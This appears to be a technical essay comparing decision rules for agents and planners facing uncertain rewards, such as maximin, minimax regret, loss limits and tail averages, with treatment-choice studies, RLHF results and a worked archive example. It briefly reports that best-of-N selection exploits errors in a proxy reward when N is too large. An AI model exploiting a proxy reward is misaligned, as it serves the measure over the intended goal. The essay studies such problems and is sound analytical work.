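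Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, make the strongest case against a standard form of caution. They measure success by win rate, which is how often the chosen reply beats one from the reference model. They prove that best-of-N is optimal by this measure if the designer tunes N well and the proxy reward rarely misorders typical replies. An earlier method with a chi-squared penalty, which others had proved better than best-of-N for expected reward, can be arbitrarily worse for win rate. Best-of-N still exploits errors in the proxy when N is too large, so they propose a different penalty that prevents this while keeping the win rate optimal.

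Win rate can be measured from comparisons alone, without choosing a zero or a unit for the reward, which is an advantage. But it ignores how much better or worse each reply is. A chatbot whose replies are slightly better nine times out of ten and disastrous the tenth time has a win rate of 90%. The result is therefore good evidence against heavy caution when all mistakes are about equally serious, but it is no evidence when a few mistakes are much worse than the rest.

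Caution may also matter less if people keep supplying comparisons during training. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) studies chatbots that follow the current reward estimate, with no bonus or penalty for uncertainty. The bound on their total shortfall over all rounds of training is only a constant factor worse than the bound with explicit bonuses, which take a lot of computation. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) adds that the reward model can finish learning which reply is best while the chatbot's probabilities are still changing. But the objective in this work still includes a KL penalty, and the result of Brekelmans and colleagues implies that a chatbot trained with this penalty already follows a worst-case rule. The greedy results are therefore evidence only against adding more caution on top of the penalty.

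## Testing how cautious each rule is, and choosing between them

A simple way to measure an agent's caution is to offer it one alternative to the status quo and vary how much that alternative could lose. Suppose the alternative gains between l and u relative to the status quo, where l is negative and u is positive. The agent chooses the alternative with probability p.

Its worst-case improvement over the status quo is pl, which is negative unless p is 0. An agent that maximises worst-case improvement therefore never acts. A maximin agent doesn't act either if the status quo has the same return under every candidate reward function.

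An agent that minimises worst-case regret has two possible mistakes to balance. If acting would have gained u, its expected regret is (1 − p)u, because it fails to act with probability 1 − p. If acting would have lost −l, its expected regret is −pl. Raising p lowers the first and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

$$(1-p)\,u=-p\,l\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=\frac{u}{u-l}$$

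With l = −2 and u = 8, the agent acts with probability 0.8 and its worst regret is 1.6. Its worst regret would be 2 if it always acted and 8 if it never did. An agent that can't randomise compares only the last two regrets, so it acts when u exceeds −l.

The next table keeps the possible gain at 8 and varies the possible loss.

| Possible loss | Probability of acting, worst-case improvement | Probability of acting, minimax regret | Minimax regret without mixing |
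| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.99 | Acts |
| 2 | 0 | 0.8 | Acts |
| 8 | 0 | 0.5 | Either |
| 32 | 0 | 0.2 | Doesn't act |

Under the improvement rule, the agent acts the same whether the possible loss is 0.1 or 32. Under minimax regret, it becomes gradually more cautious as the possible loss grows, and its expected loss never exceeds the gain it might have missed. In the last row the expected loss is at most 6.4, but the agent has a one in five chance of losing 32.

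Anyone who can observe an agent's choices can run this test without seeing its code, but the results don't always identify the rule. For example, an agent that minimises regret without randomising and one that averages the best and worst cases both act when u exceeds −l. Adding a third option can separate them, because it can change how the regret rule ranks the first two options but not how averaging ranks them.

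The result also depends on what counts as the status quo. The archive's moderate plan gains between −1 and 6 compared with doing nothing, so an agent choosing between the two by minimax regret adopts the plan with probability 6/7. The plan gains between 2 and 4 compared with the current routine, so an agent following any of the three rules adopts it.

### Choosing treatments

Economists and statisticians have compared these rules for decades in treatment choice, where a planner decides who should receive a new drug or a training programme. The planner is unsure of the treatment's effects but not of the reward function, since everyone agrees that longer lives or higher earnings are better. With only two options, the arithmetic is the same for both kinds of uncertainty. But while a trial can reduce uncertainty about a treatment's effects, it can't show what an archive's owners care about.

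Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, considers a choice between two treatments when the planner knows only a range for each one's average outcome. Suppose the existing treatment adds 5 to 6 years of life and the new one adds 4 to 10. Under maximin, the planner keeps the existing treatment, because its worst case is 5 years and the new one's is 4. But keeping it could forgo at most 5 years and switching could lose at most 2, so a planner who minimises worst-case regret switches. If this planner can treat people differently, they give the new treatment to 5/7 of them, by the formula above.

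If a planner treats a fraction of a population instead of tossing one coin for everybody, the result is certain to be close to the average, but people with the same condition receive different care. A planner who won't accept that has to use the version of the rule without mixing, the only kind that *Evidence Aggregation for Treatment Choice* (2021) considers.

*Inequality Sensitive Optimal Treatment Assignment* (2024) discusses a special case from the econometrician Jörg Stoye, in which the existing treatment has a known success rate and nothing is known about the new one. If the known rate is 70%, the new treatment's rate could be up to 70 percentage points lower or 30 points higher, so a planner using minimax regret gives it to 30% of patients. The paper proves that a planner who dislikes inequality would give the new treatment to more patients, because they value the existing treatment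 at less than its average success rate.

### When data make no difference

As with Savage's ladder, maximin can mean keeping the existing treatment whatever the data show. Manski published a result of this kind in 2004, and Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023) prove a more general version in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*. It applies when the existing treatment's worst possible return can occur in a case where the new treatment is no better. No rule can beat the existing treatment in that case, so no rule can guarantee more than that worst return. The planner can guarantee the same return by ignoring the data and always keeping the existing treatment.

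For example, suppose the status quo returns 0 and a planner adopts the new treatment only if a trial estimates a gain above 5, with a standard error of 1. If the true effect is −1, the trial will still produce such an estimate about once in a billion times. The planner's expected return in that case is very slightly below 0, so never adopting the treatment is better under maximin.

If both treatments have unknown returns that could be arbitrarily bad, every way of choosing between them has the same worst case. Maximin then doesn't favor the status quo or any other option, as Montiel Olea and colleagues point out.

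Minimax regret does use the data, but it may not pick out a single decision rule. Montiel Olea and colleagues study a planner who relies on trials from other countries. In an example with numbers calibrated to a real case, the effect at home may differ from the effect in the most similar country by up to 18.75, and the estimate from that country has a standard error of 3.9. If the estimate is 10, the effect at home could plausibly be anywhere from −8.75 to 28.75, and the two-option formula gives a 0.77 probability of adopting the policy. Of two rules that both minimise worst-case regret, one gives almost exactly this probability and the other gives 0.76. If the estimate is 20, the planner adopts the policy for certain under the first rule and with probability 0.92 under the second. They prove that infinitely many rules minimise worst-case regret when the uncertainty is large enough, and recommend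 the one that randomises least often.

These guarantees are averages over all the samples a planner might have drawn. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, stresses that they apply to the method of reaching recommendations, not to the recommendation that one particular sample produces. Opocher also interprets worst-case regret as the largest expected bill the planner would face if they had to compensate people for every wrong decision.

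### Counting harm more than missed benefit

Minimax regret treats a year of life lost through a bad new treatment like a year missed by refusing a good one. Many people think that causing harm is worse. Tetenov, in *Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria*, therefore allows the two kinds of regret to have different weights. If regret from a harmful change counts K times as much, the agent in the two-option test acts with probability

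$$p=\frac{u}{u-K\,l}$$

With l = −2 and u = 8, this probability is 0.8 for K = 1, 0.5 for K = 4 and about 0.29 for K = 10. As K grows, it approaches 0, which is the choice under worst-case improvement. A designer can therefore use K to set any degree of caution between the two rules.

Conventional statistical tests contain such a weight implicitly. In an example from *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019), patients with a usually terminal cancer live one year on average with the existing treatment. With a new treatment, they would live an average of either four months or five years. A standard trial has a 5% chance of adopting the new treatment if it is worse and a 20% chance of rejecting it if it is better. The expected regret is 1/30 of a year if the new treatment is worse and 4/5 of a year if it is better. Swapping the two error rates would change these to 2/15 and 1/5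 of a year.

By the regret standard, the conventional test is worse than no trial. Without a trial, the worst regret is 2/3 of a year if everyone gets the new treatment and 4/7 of a year if 6/7 of patients get it. The conventional error rates balance the two regrets only if K is 24, meaning that a year lost through the new treatment counts as much as 24 years missed by refusing it. Few doctors would defend that number, but they may defend the test for other reasons, such as keeping manufacturers from marketing useless drugs.

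*When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026) adds the option of paying for more evidence, so a researcher who has seen a first result can adopt the policy, reject it or collect a second sample. The paper proves that, for any K, the researcher minimises worst-case regret by collecting the second sample when the first result falls between two thresholds. An agent that can question its owners faces a similar choice, and one that can only act or stay idle may look more cautious, or more reckless, than it would if it could ask.

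### Job training with hidden differences

Jin and colleagues extend their improvement rule from the baseline "treat nobody" to any baseline. If the interval of possible effects contains zero, the planner keeps the baseline's decision, whereas a planner using minimax regret applies the two-option formula.

One paper applied maximin and the improvement rule to data on 9,223 applicants in an American job-training study. A computer had randomly chosen who was eligible, but about 23% of people didn't follow their assignment, so those who trained may have differed in motivation or health from those who didn't. A number Λ limits how much such hidden factors could have changed a person's odds of training. Λ = 1 means they had no effect, and Λ = 2 means they could have at most doubled or halved the odds.

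At Λ = 1, the maximin and improvement rules both assigned nearly everyone to training. Once Λ reached 1.5, the improvement rule assigned almost nobody, because the lower end of the interval was below zero for nearly all applicants. The maximin rule changed more slowly: at Λ = 2 it selected people with at least 10.5 years of education and previous earnings below $35,144, and from Λ = 2.5 it selected only about 4.6% of applicants. A minimax-regret policy from earlier work assigned about 96% of the same applicants to training.

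These shares show how far apart the rules can be, but they overstate the effect of the rule itself, because the regret policy used intervals that came from the random eligibility while the other two used intervals that came from Λ. Jin and colleagues also object that a policy of training 96% of applicants does little to target the programme, but training nearly all applicants is not a fault if most of them benefit.

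In a simulation with 2,000 people per run and a known true Λ of about 4.5, the improvement rule produced higher average welfare when the planner assumed a Λ smaller than the true one, while maximin did better when the assumed Λ was larger. The size of the candidate set can therefore determine which rule does better.

The results changed again when Jin and colleagues also let the planner leave the decision to the applicants, as the original programme had done. The planner knows the average outcome of that arrangement from the data, so it doesn't have to assume a worst case. At Λ = 1.5, the maximin rule left the choice to 98.5% of job-training applicants and, in the same test with Head Start, to the families of about 91% of children. An agent with a similar option to defer to its owners can be very cautious without being idle.

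### One algorithm with two measures of success

The treatment studies rarely use the same algorithm for different rules. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, do, with uncertain rewards. Their method, BROIL, starts from a sample of reward functions with probabilities, usually inferred from demonstrations. For each one it calculates a score ψ, which is either the policy's return or that return minus the demonstrator's. The agent maximises

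$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\psi]+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}[\psi]$$

The first term is the average score. The second term, the conditional value at risk, is the average score in the worst 1 − α of cases, so α = 0.95 means the worst 5%. With λ = 1 the agent considers only the first term, and with λ = 0 only the second. As α approaches 1, the second term becomes the worst score in the sample. The agent can then follow maximin or the improvement rule, depending on which score it uses.

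Calculating the tail average doesn't require sorting the cases. It equals

$$\max_{\sigma}\;\Bigl(\sigma-\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(\sigma-\psi,\,0)\bigr]\Bigr)$$

where σ acts as a cutoff for the tail. For each sampled reward function, the agent adds one variable that is at least 0 and at least σ − ψ. Both scores are linear in the visitation frequencies, so the whole problem is a linear program. Brown and colleagues solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

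In the archive, suppose the preservation reading has a probability of 10% and the other two have 45% each. An adversary in the tail calculation can multiply any probability by up to 1/(1 − α). The agent does nothing if the adversary can raise preservation's weight to at least 5/6, which is possible when the tail is 12% of cases or less. With a 5% tail, the agent does nothing at λ = 0 and switches to the moderate plan once λ exceeds about 0.17. If the score is improvement over the current routine, the agent never prefers doing nothing to the moderate plan at any tail size.

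Brown and colleagues first tested the return version on an ageing machine. In each of four states, the agent could replace parts or do nothing. Doing nothing cost little on average, but its risk of very high costs grew as the machine aged. With λ = 1, the agent never replaced anything. With λ = 0 and a 1% tail, it sometimes replaced parts in the second and third states and always did so in the fourth. Replacing parts was the cautious choice here because it reduced the risk of very high costs. Intermediate values of λ slightly lowered the average return but greatly improved the tail.

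The second test compared the two scores on a small grid of white and red cells with unknown penalties. A demonstrator had crossed only white cells and had not shown what to do in one corner. With λ = 0 and a 5% tail, the agent that scored its own return took a shortcut through a red cell, because white cells might also carry a large penalty and the detour crossed more of them. The agent that scored its improvement over the demonstrator avoided red cells, because the demonstrator had never entered one and a red penalty would therefore lower only the agent's return. As λ rose, this agent also began to take the shortcut.

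The second test shows clearly that the benchmark alone can change what a cautious agent does. It is weaker evidence that BROIL is better than other methods. Brown and colleagues found that BROIL beat a fully adversarial method and one that ignores risk, but they judged all the methods on the same sample of reward functions that BROIL had used for planning. The ranking could change if the true reward function were unlike any in the sample.

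*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to continuous states and unknown dynamics. The agent runs its current policy, scores those runs under every sampled reward function, and checks each score to find the cutoff σ. It then adjusts the policy to raise both the average score and the scores below the cutoff. This takes more calculation than ordinary training but no additional runs. The method did much better than other imitation methods when there were too few demonstrations to make the reward clear.

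### Limiting the loss

A designer without probabilities can combine the rules directly. One useful combination minimises worst-case regret but never accepts an expected loss of more than t compared with doing nothing. If f₀ stands for doing nothing and Vᵢ is the best return under candidate rᵢ, the agent solves

$$\min_{f\in F,\;\delta}\;\delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_i-r_i\cdot f\le\delta,\quad r_i\cdot f\ge r_i\cdot f_0-t\quad\text{for every } i$$

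This is the linear program for minimax regret with one extra inequality per candidate. Doing nothing always satisfies the extra inequalities, so the program has a solution for any t of 0 or more.

In the archive, a plan can cause a loss only under the preservation reading. The moderate plan loses 1 under that reading and gains 6 under the order reading, which is more gain per unit of loss than the ambitious plan or the routine offers. For t up to 1, the agent therefore adopts the moderate plan with probability t and otherwise does nothing. Its worst regret is then 10 − 6t, under the order reading. Above t = 1, it can lower its regret only by shifting probability from the moderate plan to the ambitious one.

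| Loss limit t | Do nothing | Moderate plan | Ambitious plan | Worst regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 7 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 6/7 | 1/7 | 3.4 |
| 32/11 or more | 0 | 8/11 | 3/11 | 2.9 |

Up to t = 1, each extra unit of permitted loss lowers the worst regret by 6. Beyond that, each unit lowers it by only 4/7, so most owners would probably set the limit at 1. At t = 32/11, the agent reaches the ordinary minimax-regret mixture, and raising the limit further has no effect.

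The limit applies to the average over the agent's random draw. At t = 2, the agent has one chance in seven of choosing the ambitious plan, which could lose 8. A designer who wants to limit the loss in every outcome should first remove any plan whose worst loss exceeds the limit, then minimise regret over the rest.

The designer can also measure the loss against the current routine. The ordinary minimax-regret mixture beats the routine by 45/11 under order, 35/11 under ease of finding and 1/11 under preservation, so requiring the agent never to do worse than the routine would not change the choice in this case. The margin under preservation is small and holds only on average.

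### Percentiles, tails and Hurwicz's rule

Other compromises use the returns themselves. A percentile rule maximises the return that the agent reaches with a chosen probability α. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a rule that needs no probabilities over the readings. It gives weight h to each option's best return and 1 − h to its worst. The table shows what the archive's agent does under each rule if it must pick a single plan. Where a rule needs probabilities, they are again 45%, 45% and 10%.

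| Rule | Does nothing | Moderate plan | Ambitious plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regret with loss limit t | t below 1 | t of 1 or more | Never |
| Harm weighted K times in regret | K above 10 | K from 1/2 to 10 | K below 1/2 |
| Tail average | Tail below 12% | Tail above 12% | Never |
| Percentile | α above 90% | α from 45% to 90% | α below 45% |
| Hurwicz | h below 1/7 | h from 1/7 to 7/11 | h above 7/11 |

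The percentile rule has a serious weakness. At α = 90%, it ignores the preservation reading completely, so the agent would still choose the moderate plan if that plan lost 1,000 under that reading instead of 1. The tail average would change with the larger loss. Maximising a percentile of the return is also NP-hard when rewards are uncertain, while maximising the tail average takes only a linear program. Brown and colleagues chose the tail average for these reasons.

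Hurwicz's rule uses only the highest and lowest returns for each plan, so it ignores every reading in between. Like maximin's, its result also depends on the zero of each reward function. If 9 were added to the preservation column, the agent would never choose to do nothing, whatever the value of h.

An agent can sometimes offer a shortlist instead of choosing one plan itself. *Regret-Based Budgeted Decision Rules Under Severe Uncertainty* (Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes, 2024) proposes rules that return at most k options. One rule measures each listed option's regret against the options left off the list, then picks the list whose lowest regret is smallest. In the paper's example with five options, the best list of one contains the fourth option, but the best list of two contains the first and second. A designer therefore can't rely on building a good shortlist by starting with the single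 best option and adding to it. For the archive, the best list of two contains the moderate and ambitious plans, which would let the owners make the choice that depends most on their values.

### An order for the choices

Before comparing rules, the designer should find out whether there is a safe baseline. Doing nothing may not be safe, as the ageing machine shows. If the people affected already rely on a tolerable arrangement, worst-case improvement or a loss limit protects them from a change for the worse. If every option could end badly, minimax regret at least accounts for what could be gained.

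The designer should next check whether the zero and the units mean anything. If the zero is arbitrary, the designer should avoid maximin, Hurwicz's rule, and percentiles or tail averages of the return, unless a baseline's return is subtracted first. If the units are arbitrary too, the sizes of regrets and improvements mean little, but the agent can still rely on a policy that beats the baseline under every candidate. The archive's moderate plan beats the routine under every candidate, so an owner who trusts only the order of the returns in each column of the table can still accept it.

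The designer must also ask whether the set is likely to contain the true reward function, since no guarantee holds otherwise. Manski points out more generally that decision theory works with known unknowns and doesn't cover possibilities that nobody thought of. If the designer doubts that the set is complete, letting the agent ask questions and start with changes that people can inspect is better than adding more reward functions until the agent does nothing.

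Reversibility matters next, because a mistake does more harm when it can't be undone. If people can undo a change, they can try the regret-minimising plan on a small part of the archive and correct it later. If the change destroys something, a strict limit on each possible outcome is more appropriate than a limit on the average. The designer can apply the strict limit only to irreversible actions, leaving the agent free to take reasonable risks elsewhere.

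Ease of computation should be the last consideration, because a rule that is easy to compute may be wrong for the problem. If the dynamics are known and there are only a few candidate reward functions, every rule here except the percentile rule can be solved as a linear program or by checking each plan. If the candidates fill a whole region, only minimax regret, of these rules, becomes hard to compute. The designer may then have to measure regret against a short list of rival policies and report the possible error.

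### Signs of the wrong rule

Some mistakes show up only when the designer changes the problem slightly and reruns the calculation. If adding a constant to one candidate reward function changes the policy, and nobody can say what a return of zero means for that candidate, the designer should not be using the return itself. If removing the least plausible candidate turns an idle agent into an active one, that candidate determined the decision. The designer may want this if the candidate describes a catastrophe, but should then be able to defend including it.

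Another warning sign is that an agent keeps learning without changing what it does. Under maximin, this can happen even when trials strongly favour a change. Under worst-case improvement, it happens whenever new evidence narrows the interval of possible gains but the interval still includes zero. In the two-option test, evidence that shrinks the interval from between −2 and 8 to between −0.1 and 8 doesn't change this agent's choice, though most people would then act.

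With minimax regret, the designer should check whether the agent is too incautious. The agent may be giving substantial probability to a plan with a disastrous worst case, or its choice may depend on an upper bound that nobody checked. If removing an option that the agent never takes changes its policy, the designer should also check the list of options used to calculate regret.

If the worst-case improvement is negative, as it was in the tests with correlated proxies, the designer should check the calculation before blaming the rule.
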